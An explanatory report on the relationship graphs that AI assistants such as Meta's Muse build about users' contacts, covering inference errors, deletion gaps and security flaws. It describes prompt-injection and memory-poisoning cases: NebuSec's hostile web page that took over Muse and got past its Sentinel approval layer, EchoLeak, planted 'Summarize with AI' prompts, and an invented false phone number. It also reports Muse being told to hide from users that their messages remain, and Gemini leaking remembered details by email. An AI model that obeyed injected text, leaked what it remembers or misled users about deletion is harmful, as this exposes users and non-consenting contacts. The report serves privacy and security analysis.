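# Relationship graphs built by AI assistants: risks of leakage, manipulation and misuse

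## What a relationship graph is and how an assistant builds one

AI assistants are programs that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and do tasks for one person, such as reading mail, booking tables and writing replies. Many now have a memory, which keeps information from one conversation for use in later ones. Much of what people tell an assistant is about other people. A relationship graph is the part of the memory that covers those people. It records whom the user knows, how they are connected, and what each relationship is like.

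"Graph" has its mathematical sense here. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, describes a form in which nodes stand for remembered items and edges for the relations among them. This graph is stored outside the language model and persists between sessions, so someone can open, edit or copy it. Anyone the graph describes is a contact, whether or not they appear in the user's phone book. Many contacts are non-users, who have no account with the assistant and have agreed to nothing. Meta's assistant Muse, released in September 2026, keeps pages on non-users too, according to TIME's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026).

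### From three messages to three people

Ana, an invented user, has connected her phone and email to an assistant. In one week it processes three messages. Ana types, "Remind me to call my sister Nina on Sunday, she's worn out." Nina texts Ana, "Greg put me on nights again. I can't say no to him right now." A man called Joel emails Ana, "Has N said anything about the 800 I lent? I don't like to chase."

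Only Ana's request was meant for the assistant. The other two messages reach it because Ana has given it access to her accounts, which is the first step in building the graph. Privacy International's *Your future AI Assistant still needs to earn your trust* lists messaging and email apps, calendars and contacts among the things an assistant needs to be useful, and warns that combining them creates a dataset that reveals more than the separate sources do. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, explains that Google offers such a connection for Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search, and that it is off by default. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* reported that OpenAI announced an optional record of the apps and websites a person uses in August 2026. Users also tell assistants a good deal about their relatives without thinking of it as disclosure. *When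 your AI knows you better than anyone*, a guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, gives the example of someone asking whether a grandmother is entitled to rent protection.

The next step is to recognise people. Published designs for two commercial memory systems, Zep and Mem0, show how this works. Zep keeps the raw message and gives it to a language model together with the four messages before it (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025, *Zep*). The model lists the people and things mentioned, and the sender goes on the list automatically. Ana's three messages yield five labels: Ana, Nina, Greg, Joel and "N".

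In practice, a language model then also decides whether "N" is a new person. Zep converts each name into a list of 1,024 numbers, with similar names getting similar lists. It fetches the closest existing entries, along with any that match in a text search, and asks the model whether the new name duplicates one of them. Mem0 reuses an existing node when the similarity passes a set threshold (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025). The assistant would probably treat "N" as Nina.

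That merge is the weakest step in building the graph. *Time and Space* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a family in which "mom" means the user's mother in some records and the mother-in-law in others, so a bank transfer marked "mom living expenses" could refer to either woman. Once the software has recorded a wrong link, it looks exactly like a right one and is hard to correct with later evidence. The paper proposes keeping every candidate until further evidence separates them, and asking the user if the candidates lead to different answers. This takes more computation, since two ambiguous names with three candidates each produce nine versions of the context to check. The paper's design for this layer has not been built.

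Once the software has settled who the people are, it extracts the ties between them. Mem0's language model goes through pairs of names and writes triplets, each with a source, a labelled relation and a target, such as "Nina, sister of, Ana". Its instructions are to reason about implicit information as well as explicit statements. It therefore infers some ties while extracting others, and records both in the same format. For Ana's messages, the result might look like this.

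| Person | Entry | Basis | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | Ana's sister | Stated by Ana | Some people call a sister-in-law or close friend "sister" |
| Nina | Worn out | Stated by Ana | Ana's impression; Nina may see it differently |
| Nina | Owes Joel 800 | Inferred from "N" | N may be Nadia, Nick or anyone else |
| Nina | Short of money | Inferred from the loan and the shifts | Falls if N is someone else; she may also just be slow to repay |
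| Greg | Put Nina on nights | Stated by Nina | Little room for error |
| Greg | Nina's employer | Inferred | He may be a supervisor, or a colleague who draws up the rota |
| Greg | In conflict with Nina | Inferred from "again" | She may be grumbling about a boss she likes |
| Joel | Lent someone 800 | Stated by Joel | His side of the story; the other person may call it a gift |
| Joel | Ana's friend | Inferred from tone | He could be a cousin or a former partner |

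Someone reading the rows about Nina and Greg might also infer that Nina cannot refuse her employer because she is in debt. None of the three messages contains this claim, and it depends on a single initial. It would be the most useful line in the graph to anyone who wanted to put pressure on Nina.

### How reliable the guesses are

Few studies have directly tested this kind of guessing, and the results are poor. *Who Are They to Each Other?* (Guan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could tell how the two speakers in each of 607 recorded conversations were related. Working from transcripts, GPT-5 mini told acquaintances from strangers in about 68 to 71% of cases, depending on the method, while always answering "familiar" would have scored 73%. Among the 441 pairs who knew each other, it named the type of relationship correctly in 40 to 46% of cases, while always answering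 "friends" would have scored 62%. Family was the worst category, with at most 11% right, perhaps partly because the labels separated siblings and parents from family in general. The more capable GPT-5.4 models did no better, and people found the task hard too. An assistant with a year of Ana's mail has far more to go on than one transcript, so these figures are better read as a rough lower bound than as an estimate of what a deployed product achieves.

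Google's own list of known faults is perhaps better evidence for products. In *Building Personal Intelligence*, Venkatachary (2026) writes that Gemini can mistake a mother for a grandmother, label a sibling as a friend, miss a divorce or a death, and assume the user likes heavy metal because they bought concert tickets for a brother who does. In this account, Gemini works out family relationships by searching mail and photos when a question arrives. An assistant that stores a relationship graph can make the same mistakes, and they then remain in the graph.

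Models may also be too confident when they interpret other people's behaviour. *What Did They Mean?* (Yuan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 24 ambiguous social situations, and only 9 of the 72 answers preserved the uncertainty. In one situation, a friend had not repaid a debt, which might have reflected forgetfulness or avoidance. Gemini leaned towards one reading and recommended a gentle conversation with the friend. The study is small, a single coder applied a strict criterion, and the models date from March 2025. But the tendency is awkward for software meant to turn "I don't like to chase" into an entry about Joel's state of mind.

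Designers have proposed several ways to keep guesses from being treated as facts. The prompts in *AI YOU Town* (2026), a prototype that estimates the state of a relationship from dialogue, tell the model to treat uncertain interpretations "as candidates, not facts". *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) keeps objective information, subjective beliefs and summaries in separate stores. In *REAL* (2026), the language model gives each fact an initial confidence score based on how surely the speaker worded it. That score would not have helped Nina, because Joel's wording is quite firm and the doubt is about whom he means.

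Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), the report of a workshop on portable AI memory, recommends strictly separating facts the user has declared from inferences the model has drawn, and making the inferences visible and open to correction. This is sensible for facts about Ana but only partly adequate for facts about Nina, because what Ana declares about Nina is still Ana's account, and Ana is the one who can inspect and correct it.

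### Updating, deleting and retrieving

Suppose the loan is real and Nina repays it in March. Zep's software compares the new fact with older ones about the same people, finds the contradiction, and gives the debt an end date. It keeps the entry as history, and Mem0 likewise marks outdated relations as invalid but keeps them. This is useful because a user may ask what was true last winter, but it also means a relationship graph accumulates settled debts and finished quarrels. Nguyen and colleagues add that replacing old facts with new ones is the wrong rule for some conflicts, because a user may be correcting something that was never true, or two statements may both be true in different settings.

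If Ana deletes Joel's email, the entry "short of money" may remain, because the software derived it from the email and stored it separately. Nguyen and colleagues describe this problem, in which a claim remains in a profile after its evidence is deleted, and consider it an open question whether any automatic clean-up would be reliable.

Retrieval determines how the stored material affects an answer. When Ana asks for a birthday present for Nina, Mem0's software finds Nina's node and follows its incoming and outgoing ties to assemble the surrounding part of the graph. In parallel, it compares the whole question with every stored triplet and keeps the close matches. The language model then receives the results as text. Greg and the 800 are one tie away from Nina, so a question about presents can easily bring them into the prompt. This is usually harmless, and the model may even suggest something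 inexpensive, which Ana would consider tactful.

### What an address book leaves out

An address book records that Ana has a number for Joel, and a social network's friend list records that they accepted each other, and perhaps when. Even knowing only that two people are connected reveals more than people expect, but neither list records how close they are, what they have fallen out over or what one of them needs from the other.

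A language model can fill in the fields of a relationship graph in fine detail. In *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026), a study of mental health inference from young people's private messages, the model guesses the type of relationship with each correspondent and gives its reason, notes who starts conversations, counts the long stretches in which the participant got no reply, and records who comforts whom, with short quotations as support. TIME found that Muse's pages cover how people met, their disputes, and "tensions and alliances" within a group. Few people have written down such an account of their own friends. The nearest older equivalent is a diary, but the assistant that keeps a relationship graph can also answer email.

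People want assistants to have this knowledge for ordinary reasons. Privacy International imagines asking an assistant to book a tapas restaurant and invite everyone from the book club, which it can do only if it knows who is in the club. Cheng and colleagues start from a question that only linked records can answer: "When my mother was last in hospital, where was I?" Woodward calls the linking of Google's apps a top user request and describes a spring break that Gemini planned around the family's interests and past trips. Participants in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) liked having basic information carried over into new conversations, and some valued a sense of companionship enough to set their privacy worries aside. In a passage quoted in Winnipeg Free Press' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026),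 Mark Zuckerberg describes an agent that works around the clock "to improve your relationships", along with health, career and finances. An assistant cannot do much for a relationship it has no information about, but storing that information also exposes it.

### Prompt injection and contextual integrity

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants text in a web page, email or file that an assistant reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them. If Joel's email had ended with a line telling the assistant to send everything it has on Nina to another address, a vulnerable assistant might have complied, and Ana would have seen nothing odd. Privacy International mentions that the text can also arrive in a doctored image that the user asks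 the assistant to analyse, or even in the name of a Spotify playlist. Venkatachary reports that Google has worked to increase Gemini's resistance to such attacks, which does not mean Gemini is immune. An assistant that builds a relationship graph is particularly exposed because it gets its material by reading what other people send.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity defines privacy as information flowing according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Sharing the same fact can therefore be acceptable in one setting but not another. Joel can properly ask Ana about the loan, but if Ana's assistant mentions it to Greg while arranging a lunch, the assistant breaches the terms on which Joel wrote, even though the fact is accurate and no one broke into anything. Researchers have turned the theory into working rules. A prompt in *Privacy Collapse*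 (2026) gives a model a recipient, a task and a list of memories, and has it sort the memories into those to share and those to keep private. *EP-Mem* (2026) assigns every contact a privacy level, can separate work from private life within a level, and links each category of information to the levels that may receive it. Its rules come from the user's settings and past behaviour, so they reflect the norms Nina had in mind when she texted her sister only if Ana happens to hold the same norms.

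### The parties and the harms

The risks involve four kinds of party. Ana is the user, and Nina, Greg and Joel are her contacts. The provider is the company that runs the assistant and usually holds the graph. An outsider is anyone else who gets information from the graph, whether a thief or a harmless correspondent. A contact can also be an outsider, as Joel is when the assistant answers his email. Studies of assistant privacy often include fewer parties. *InferPriv* (2026), for instance, has a user, an assistant and an outside recipient, and the secrets at stake are the user's.

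The harms also fall into four kinds:

- Theft or alteration. An outsider moves the graph out of the system, which security researchers call exfiltration, or plants false entries that affect the assistant's later behaviour, which they call memory poisoning. A false note that Joel has changed his bank account could be worth more to a thief than a copy of the whole record.
- Wrongful disclosure. The assistant tells the wrong person, with no attacker involved. In one test, *FORGETMENOT* (2026), emails that Gemini sent to third parties gave away remembered facts, the names of relatives among them. A reply can also leak by implication, and *InferPriv* counts it as a violation when a recipient can work out a sensitive fact that the text never states.
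- Deception or persuasion by others. A message to Nina that appears to come from Joel and asks for the 800 would be hard to doubt. A company can use the same knowledge lawfully, to time and word a sales pitch.
- Misuse by the user. Ana, or a jealous partner in her place, asks the assistant where Nina is weak and how to press her. Privacy International warns that assistants could become the next generation of stalkerware, the software people install to spy on partners and relatives. Encryption and passwords do nothing for Nina in that case, because the person asking is the authorised user.

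## Meta's Muse and its page for each person in the user's life

Muse is the best-documented assistant designed to keep a relationship graph. Meta announced it on 8 September 2026 as a personal agent that people message in something like a text thread, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer inside Meta's data centres that also holds the user's data. Muse had about four million users by early October, TIME reported.

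### How the instructions came out

An assistant of this kind works from instructions that the company writes and sends to the language model along with the user's request. Karan Joshi, an AI safety researcher, extracted Muse's instructions and shared them with WIRED magazine. *Meta's Muse Is Spying on All Your Friends and Family* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises WIRED's analysis of them. TIME did its own analysis and found the instructions in files and session logs that users can open through Muse's file browser. Both reports were out by 6 October.

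Reading the files did not require breaking into the system. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division, wrote on X that Meta wants users to see the files Muse writes and to explore the system's internals if they like. Files on the machine are firmer evidence than instructions recited by a chatbot, because a chatbot coaxed into reciting its instructions may make up plausible ones. A Meta spokesperson did not dispute what TIME found in the files.

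### What goes on a page

*Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that WIRED found an instruction for Muse to keep "a page for every person in the user's life". Each page is an internal record with no public address. The pages cover family, partners, friends, colleagues, collaborators and people the user only follows. Muse updates them every hour using the chats, messages and emails it has read.

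A page may start "sparse" and fill up over time under six headings. The table below shows the details that Meta lists, with a guess at what Ana's three messages would add to Nina's page. The press accounts link details to a heading only for Strengthening. The other details are sorted here based on the headings' names.

| Heading | Details Muse can record | Possible entry for Nina |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Home, occupation, birthdays and anniversaries | Works shifts, currently nights |
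| History | Past trips, resolved conflicts, recent milestones | Blank |
| The relationship | Closeness, what it rests on, how the two people act with each other, what it appears to need | Ana's sister; confides in Ana about work |
| In common | Shared interests | Blank |
| Open Threads | Continuing matters, such as an apartment move or a shared savings goal | The night shifts; the 800 owed to Joel, if "N" is Nina |
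| Strengthening | Conversation starters, dates to remember, follow-ups, ways to give support | Ring on Sunday and ask how the nights are going |

The last heading explains much of the rest. To suggest how Ana might support Nina, Muse needs a record of what is going wrong in Nina's life, so this well-meant purpose requires sensitive content.

Some of the content concerns people the user has never met. The instructions TIME found include a group's "tensions and alliances", and Nina's friction with Greg would qualify even though Ana knows of Greg only from one text. Whether Greg would get his own page depends on how literally the model interprets "every person in the user's life".

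Meta's instructions tell Muse to rely only on what it has in front of it and to treat an invented detail as worse than a blank. This is a sensible rule for a language model, which will often fill a gap with something plausible. But it does little to prevent the mistakes most likely to hurt Nina. Muse didn't invent "short of money", but the description is unfounded if "N" is somebody else. Carissa Véliz, an ethicist at Oxford, raises a related concern about what AI systems infer, "correctly or incorrectly, both concerning for different reasons".

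Other instructions encourage inference. TIME found that Meta wants Muse to identify goals that users have "not said out loud". The model therefore has to guess at unspoken wishes without inventing anything, and it must judge for itself when a guess becomes an invention.

### The notes on the user

Muse also keeps a file on the user. Each night it analyses the day's conversations, and it records which kinds of prompt from the assistant work best. One of the instructions gives an example entry: "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM." The example is evidence that Meta wants such notes, not that Muse has learned this about anyone.

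A note that a user's sister is tired can prompt a reminder to ring her, but it would also be useful to a company with something to sell. Meta's plans for making money give it some interest in sales. In *Muse's mission*, Reece (2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg telling an audience at the company's Connect event that Meta expects to profit "by taking a small fee from transactions". Reece welcomes the move away from advertising, which rewards a company for holding people's attention, but considers the new model potentially dangerous because privacy matters even more with an agent like this. TIME does not report that Meta has used the notes to encourage purchases, so for now the concern is only about the incentive.

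Meta also wants the user to feel attached. Muse has instructions to "strengthen your relationship" with the user by adapting how it talks and picking up on inside jokes, and in voice mode it must never refer to itself as AI. If this succeeds, users will presumably talk to Muse more freely, and much of what people say when they talk freely is about others.

### Meta's case

Meta first defends Muse as useful. *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta's launch announcement, gives the example of a dinner party. Muse turns a recipe video the host saved on Instagram into a grocery list, suggests a menu, and remembers the guests' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations. To do this, it must store facts about people who may never have used it. Few guests would mind, and one with a nut allergy would probably be glad.

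The second part of the case is user control. Users choose which apps Muse connects to, decide whether it may only read their mail or also send it, and can disconnect a service at any time. Muse asks before sensitive actions such as sending an email or buying something, and shows a record of everything it has done and plans to do. A separate program on the same machine, called Sentinel, has to approve whatever Muse sends to the internet. TIME notes that users can also ask for a copy of Muse's files, which lets them read every page.

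Meta adds that it keeps the data on each machine away from its advertising systems, and that nobody else's agent can reach it. This isolation matters for contacts as well as users. Nina might appear in the Muse accounts of her sister, a colleague and a former boyfriend, and nobody can compare the three pages as long as the machines stay separate. However, Wilkins reports that Meta rushed to fix a serious flaw in Muse shortly before launch.

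When TIME asked about the pages, the spokesperson replied that Muse remembers what matters most to the user, "including information about others that you choose to share". This is the weakest part of the defence, because Ana chose only once, when she connected her accounts, and that choice covered every message anyone would send her afterwards. She did not choose, in any ordinary sense, to share Nina's text about Greg, and Nina made no choice at all. The launch announcement mentions the friends' diets but does not hint at hourly revision or a page for each friend, so a user who relied on it would know little about what they were accepting on other people's behalf.

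Two of the assurances are also narrower than they appear. The promise about advertising does not rule out training, and Meta uses people's interactions to train its AI models unless they opt out. The strongest protection was not yet available when TIME published. Meta has promised a version, due later in 2026, that encrypts the whole machine with a key only the user holds, so that even Meta cannot read it. This would also help protect the data from thieves, but it would not reduce what Muse collects about Nina.

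### Shared lessons and the limits of "forget"

According to the instructions, Muse agents on different machines "teach each other through shared lessons". Before sharing a lesson, an agent must remove users' names and other identifying information. The spokesperson told TIME that Meta uses these de-identified lessons to improve the product as a whole and does not pass them directly from one machine to another.

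The two descriptions are compatible if lessons go to Meta and come back as changes to everyone's Muse. But this still means that something learned from private conversations leaves a machine that Meta describes as isolated. The risk depends on the lesson. TIME's example is about when nudges persuade best, and a lesson that people respond to short reminders in the evening exposes nobody. A lesson about how to calm two sisters who have quarrelled over a loan could reveal much more, and an unreliable AI agent decides what to remove. Even without names, a person's relationships can help identify them.

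Meta's claim that users are in control relies heavily on Muse forgetting specific things it has learned when they ask. This does not necessarily erase the messages in which they shared those things, and TIME found the instruction "Do not tell the user that their original messages may remain visible".

The instruction may be innocent, since most software deletes notes and messages separately, and an agent that brought up the chat history every time would be tiresome. But someone who asks an assistant to forget a sister's debt presumably wants it gone, and under this instruction Muse doesn't tell them that the debt is still in the chat history, so they don't know to delete it there themselves. Muse might even write the entry again if a later update rereads the old conversation, though it is unclear from TIME's report whether that happens. Nina has no equivalent of Ana's command to forget.

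### What instructions can and cannot prove

The instructions show what Meta wants Muse to collect, how often, and for what purpose. They are poor evidence of what the pages of four million users contain, because a language model may follow an instruction loosely, or follow it faithfully and find nothing to write about most people. Meta can also change the instructions at any time.

The poor results that Guan and colleagues got are a reason to doubt the accuracy of Muse's pages. The hourly revision could correct an early mistake or build further guesses on it. To find out, researchers would need users to donate both their pages and the messages they were based on. Muse's export function makes that possible, but the donated files would contain information about many people who had not agreed to take part.

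### What ChatGPT saved about 65 people

Researchers have already done something similar with ChatGPT. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) recruited regular users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The participants requested their data from OpenAI under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated it. Of the 80 participants, 65 had saved memories, with 2,050 entries in all.

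The files link each memory to the message that triggered it. The researchers searched those messages for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory", and found them for 84 memories, or 4%. ChatGPT created the other 96% without a detectable request, which OpenAI's documentation allows when the information might be useful later. The true share of requests may be somewhat higher, because the search terms given in the paper are English and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. Even if the search missed three out of four requests, ChatGPT would still have created more than four-fifths of the memories without being asked.

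GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models, then sorted the entries by content. It classified 28% as containing personal data under the GDPR, and 7% as containing data in the law's specially protected categories, such as health. About a third of the participants had health information in memory, although OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive details unless the user asks. The 28% is rough, because when two of the researchers labelled 100 entries by hand, their labels matched each other's 88% of the time but the model's only 74%. It is also probably lower than the share the law covers, since the GDPR applies to any information relating to an identifiable person, which includes nearly everything in a named user's account.

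The model also found psychological information in 52% of entries, and it agreed with the human labels on this 93% of the time. Nearly three-quarters of these entries recorded a desire, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals, so the 52% figure is less alarming than it sounds. Emotions appeared in 14% of the psychological entries, or about 7% of all entries. One of the more intimate entries recorded a user's fear of failure, especially in major career decisions.

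Most entries reflected what people had typed. Given the user's history, GPT-4o rated 77% of entries as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the unsupported entries probably came from uploaded files that GPT-4o never saw. In a typical weakly supported entry, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." The paper's headline result is that 84% of memories are directly grounded in what users wrote. That figure is a looser measure, the average share of an entry's words that appear anywhere in the user's history, including earlier memories. It drops to 47% when entries are compared only with the message that triggered them.

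This is only partly reassuring for a relationship graph, since none of these percentages separates facts about the user from facts about other people. The sample was also small, nearly three-quarters male, and almost entirely from the United States and Europe.

In the conversations that produced memories, only about one user message in eleven led ChatGPT to write an entry. Dash and colleagues also trained other models to imitate ChatGPT's choices and had them write an entry for every message. The share of entries with personal data rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%. Even this modest increase may be an overestimate, because the researchers had first removed many messages without personal content. The number of entries would grow much more than the share. Muse goes through everything once an hour, so it is closer to the models that wrote an entry for every message than to the ChatGPT in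 the study.

The researchers also built a tool that rewords a message before the user sends it. For example, it turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a request for strategies for quitting. In a small test of 36 messages, nearly all of the reworded versions revealed less about the user. Ana could use the tool for her own messages, but it wouldn't change the ones Nina and Joel send her.

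### Five assistants under test

Donated data show what an assistant saved, but testers who invent a user know every fact they gave the assistant and can check its answers against them. The *FORGETMENOT* audit used two invented people with 83 personal details each, such as blood type and mother's maiden name. The researchers chose rare values so that a correct answer would suggest memory rather than a guess. In June and July 2026, before Muse's release, they entered the details into free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika.

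In one round, the simulated user mentioned the details in passing during ordinary requests. In the other, it pasted in a text, such as an email or a set of notes, that included words like "remember", and asked for a summary or a rewrite. The simulated user never meant the assistant to store anything. The researchers then deleted the chat history, checked any memory the assistant displayed, and asked about the details one at a time. In a further stage, they also deleted the saved memories and asked again.

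| Assistant | Details stored after ordinary chat | Details stored after pasted text | Answers still revealing a detail after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81% | 84% | 18% |
| Gemini | 34% | 45% | 4% |
| Copilot | 40% | 65% | 10% |
| Claude | 31% | 47% | 2% |
| Replika | 59% | 47% | 15% |

In four of the five, pasted text led to more storage. The model probably mistook a word in the document for a command from the user, a problem similar to, but milder than, prompt injection. This could easily happen to Ana, because people often write "remember" in emails.

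The pasted texts contained only the account holder's own details, so the audit did not test what happens when Ana pastes in an email about Nina. Similar results would be unsurprising, since the mechanism does not seem to depend on whose details they are, but this is conjecture. The closest evidence is the category for family and relationships, which includes marital status and relatives' names. ChatGPT stored 86% of these details after ordinary chat. In the pasted-text round, the five assistants accepted family details for saving in 69% of cases on average, compared with 30% for identifiers such as phone and passport numbers. Copilot accepted all the family details. Providers seem to have designed their safeguards to protect numbers useful to identity thieves more than facts about relationships.

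Users could not see everything the assistants remembered about them. After ordinary chat, direct questions recovered, on average, 21 percentage points more of the details than the assistants' memory screens displayed. Gemini and Copilot displayed none of the details, but questions recovered 30% from Gemini and 35% from Copilot. Muse's file browser looks better than its rivals' memory screens if the files contain everything Muse keeps, which a similar audit would need to check first.

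Deletion worked better than inspection but was still incomplete. After the researchers deleted everything they could, ChatGPT still revealed that one of the invented users was estranged from their parents and had moved in with a partner, facts that concern other people as much as the user. Slow processing may explain some of this, since providers warn of delays and the researchers waited only 48 hours. Gemini's numbers also need a caveat, because the option to delete all its saved memories was unavailable and the researchers cleared its activity history instead.

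Of the five assistants, only Gemini would send emails by itself during the tests. Stored details not mentioned in the current conversation reached the outside recipient in 32% of attempts, and 59 of the 83 details leaked at least once. One was that an invented user had been disinherited after coming out as gay. The researchers wrote the prompts to draw out such details and used only two invented people, so the result shows that an assistant can leak its memory by email but is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

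## The web page that took over Muse, and other thefts of assistant memory

In November 2026, the security firm NebuSec showed that a single hostile web page could compromise Muse, which opens pages on its user's behalf. Once Muse had opened the page, the researchers could change the user's conversation history and stored memories, or copy them to an outside server. Muse never asked the user for approval, according to The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026). The researchers then took full control of the user's cloud machine, including saved files, the credentials for connected accounts, and Sentinel, the program that has to approve everything Muse sends out. Several layers of protection failed to stop them, although NebuSec said each had worked as designed.

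Muse's pages about people are files on the same machine, so an intruder with that much control over Ana's machine could read or rewrite Nina's page.

The attack stayed within one user's machine and did not reach the shared server it ran on or anyone else's Muse. NebuSec reported the flaws to Muse's team and says the team fixed them all before NebuSec published its work on 20 November. Meta had not confirmed the fixes or commented when The Hacker News covered the work the next day. The demonstration involved no real users, and it is unknown whether anyone else used the flaws before they were fixed.

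The usual advice to avoid suspicious links would not have protected Ana, because Muse does the browsing for her. She might ask it to find a plumber and never see the page that took her data.

On launch day, Sheasha (2026) wrote in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that the agent "will sometimes be attacked via the data it reads", and that Meta had therefore designed the system to limit the damage. The result was mixed, because the damage stopped at one user but was close to total for that user and for everyone with a page on that machine.

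Before Muse's launch, Meta had also published a design rule for agents, the Agents Rule of Two, which names theft of private data through prompt injection as a known risk. Under the rule, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three abilities: reading material from untrusted sources, using private data, and acting on or communicating with the outside world. Muse needs all three to answer Joel's email, so its safety depends on supervision by Sentinel and the user. NebuSec's attack got past Sentinel and never triggered a request for the user's approval.

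### Flaws before and after the launch

The boundary between a user's machine and the servers that run it held in NebuSec's test, but it had been a problem for Meta in August. Koebler (2026) reports in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, for the news site 404 Media, that Meta's engineers found several flaws in the weeks before Muse came out. At least one could have let an ordinary user break out of the virtual machine and reach Meta's sensitive internal databases.

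An intruder who breaks out like this may also be able to reach other users' machines. This is the worst case for contacts such as Nina, because the intruder could then combine the pages about her from several people's Muse accounts.

Three Meta executives wrote in an internal post that the repair work began on 27 August, and called it a "mad dash". It lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends". Muse launched on 8 September, so some of the work probably continued after the public began using it. A Meta employee, whom Koebler does not name, said that teams rushed out "half-baked protections" to avoid delaying the launch, and that many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. That is one person's account, and Koebler notes that a late security push is not unusual for a major product. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its work to make Muse "safe, secure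 and private".

Another flaw became public on 25 September. The Express Tribune's *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a weakness that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine and the emails and files on it. An outside researcher had reported it through Meta's bug bounty, which pays people who find security flaws. Meta's internal incident report first rated it SEV-2, the third-highest level on a five-point scale.

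Meta did not immediately answer Reuters, but its reply appeared in the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI安全漏洞潮蔓延* (2026). Meta said it had since lowered the rating to SEV-3, because the attack worked only if the user clicked "Allow" in a security prompt, and would add a more prominent warning for cases where Muse recognises a malicious site. The News International's *Meta bolsters Muse safety warnings following security vulnerability disclosure* (2026) reports a slightly weaker claim, that the attack "typically" requires a click. Neither account mentions any victims.

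Requiring a click makes an attack harder, but by less than Meta's lower rating might suggest. Meta executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving requests reflexively. Muse therefore lets low-risk tasks go ahead once the user has authorised them, and requires further approval only for sensitive ones. This reduces the number of prompts, but a user in a hurry may still click "Allow" on a sensitive request.

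Four days earlier, the security researcher Patrick Wardle had published a different weakness, in Muse's Mac app. The Hacker News' *One Hidden Meta Muse Setting Could Let Attackers Turn the AI Assistant* (2026) describes how malicious software already running on a user's Mac could take over the assistant, read the account's chat history and give Muse orders on the user's other devices. Wardle used it to make Muse report the location of his own iPhone. In his tests, Muse drafted messages but did not send them by itself. The attack did not break into Meta's cloud. Meta called the risk low and issued a fix. Wardle still urged people not to install Muse, because an attacker who controls Muse can reach everything the user has allowed it to access.

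Outsiders found three ways into Muse within eleven weeks of its launch. This is weak evidence that Muse is less secure than its rivals, because a popular new product with large rewards for finding flaws will attract many skilled people. Meta offers up to $300,000 for a valid report, including up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects a single user. Other assistants have had comparable flaws. In June 2025 the firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. One incoming email could make Copilot leak internal data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed it and said that no customers had been affected.

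### A real theft

At least one thief has taken an assistant's memory from a real victim. Infostealers are malicious programs that collect passwords and documents and send them to criminals. Hudson Rock, a firm that tracks them, found that one had copied the files of OpenClaw from a victim's computer. OpenClaw is an assistant that people run on their own computers, where it keeps its memory as ordinary text files. *Hackers steal OpenClaw configuration in emerging AI agent threat* (Paganini, 2026) reported the case on 17 February, nearly seven months before Muse's launch.

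The thief got an access token, a private cryptographic key, the assistant's standing instructions and its memory files. A criminal would normally look for the token and the key. The program took the memory files in a general sweep for sensitive file types and folder names, and had no component aimed at OpenClaw.

Hudson Rock writes that the memory files "likely contain" logs of the victim's activities, private messages and calendar events. It inferred this partly from the assistant's instructions, which encouraged reading and organising, but published none of the memories. There is no evidence that the thief read them. The case therefore shows that criminals can end up with an assistant's memory, but not that they want it or know how to use it.

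Hudson Rock expects that to change. It predicts that makers of infostealers will add components that target assistants, as they have for the Chrome browser and the messaging app Telegram. The prediction is plausible, though a security firm has an interest in making it. Once the files are on a criminal's computer, a language model can search them for relatives, debts and quarrels at little cost, so even an accidental theft may become worth exploiting.

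### Planting a false entry

Memory poisoning now also happens outside the laboratory, though so far most of the known culprits are marketers. In February, Microsoft (2026) described numerous attempts by companies to make assistants remember and recommend them. According to Search Engine Journal, Microsoft counted more than 50 hidden prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

The companies placed the prompts behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in, including an instruction meant to influence later recommendations. Microsoft's figures count attempts rather than altered memories, and it found that the attempts varied in effectiveness. The figures also concern brands rather than people, but they show that planting a memory doesn't require criminal expertise. An assistant that accepts a stranger's claim about a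 supplier might also accept one about a user's relative.

Suppose someone plants the sentence "Nina has a new phone number" in Ana's relationship graph. A week later, a message from that number asks Ana to help with the 800. Ana is unsure, so she asks her assistant whose number it is, and the assistant says it is Nina's. A criminal with only a stolen copy of the graph would still have to overcome Ana's doubts. Here, the planted sentence misleads Ana when she checks the number, as people tell her to do.

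A false entry can also outlast the break-in. Repairing a flaw prevents further theft, but whatever the attacker wrote stays in the graph until someone notices it. Ana has little reason to look, and the planted entry may look like all the others if she does. Muse's hourly revision could correct it after a message from Nina's real number, or it could keep both numbers and treat one as her work phone.

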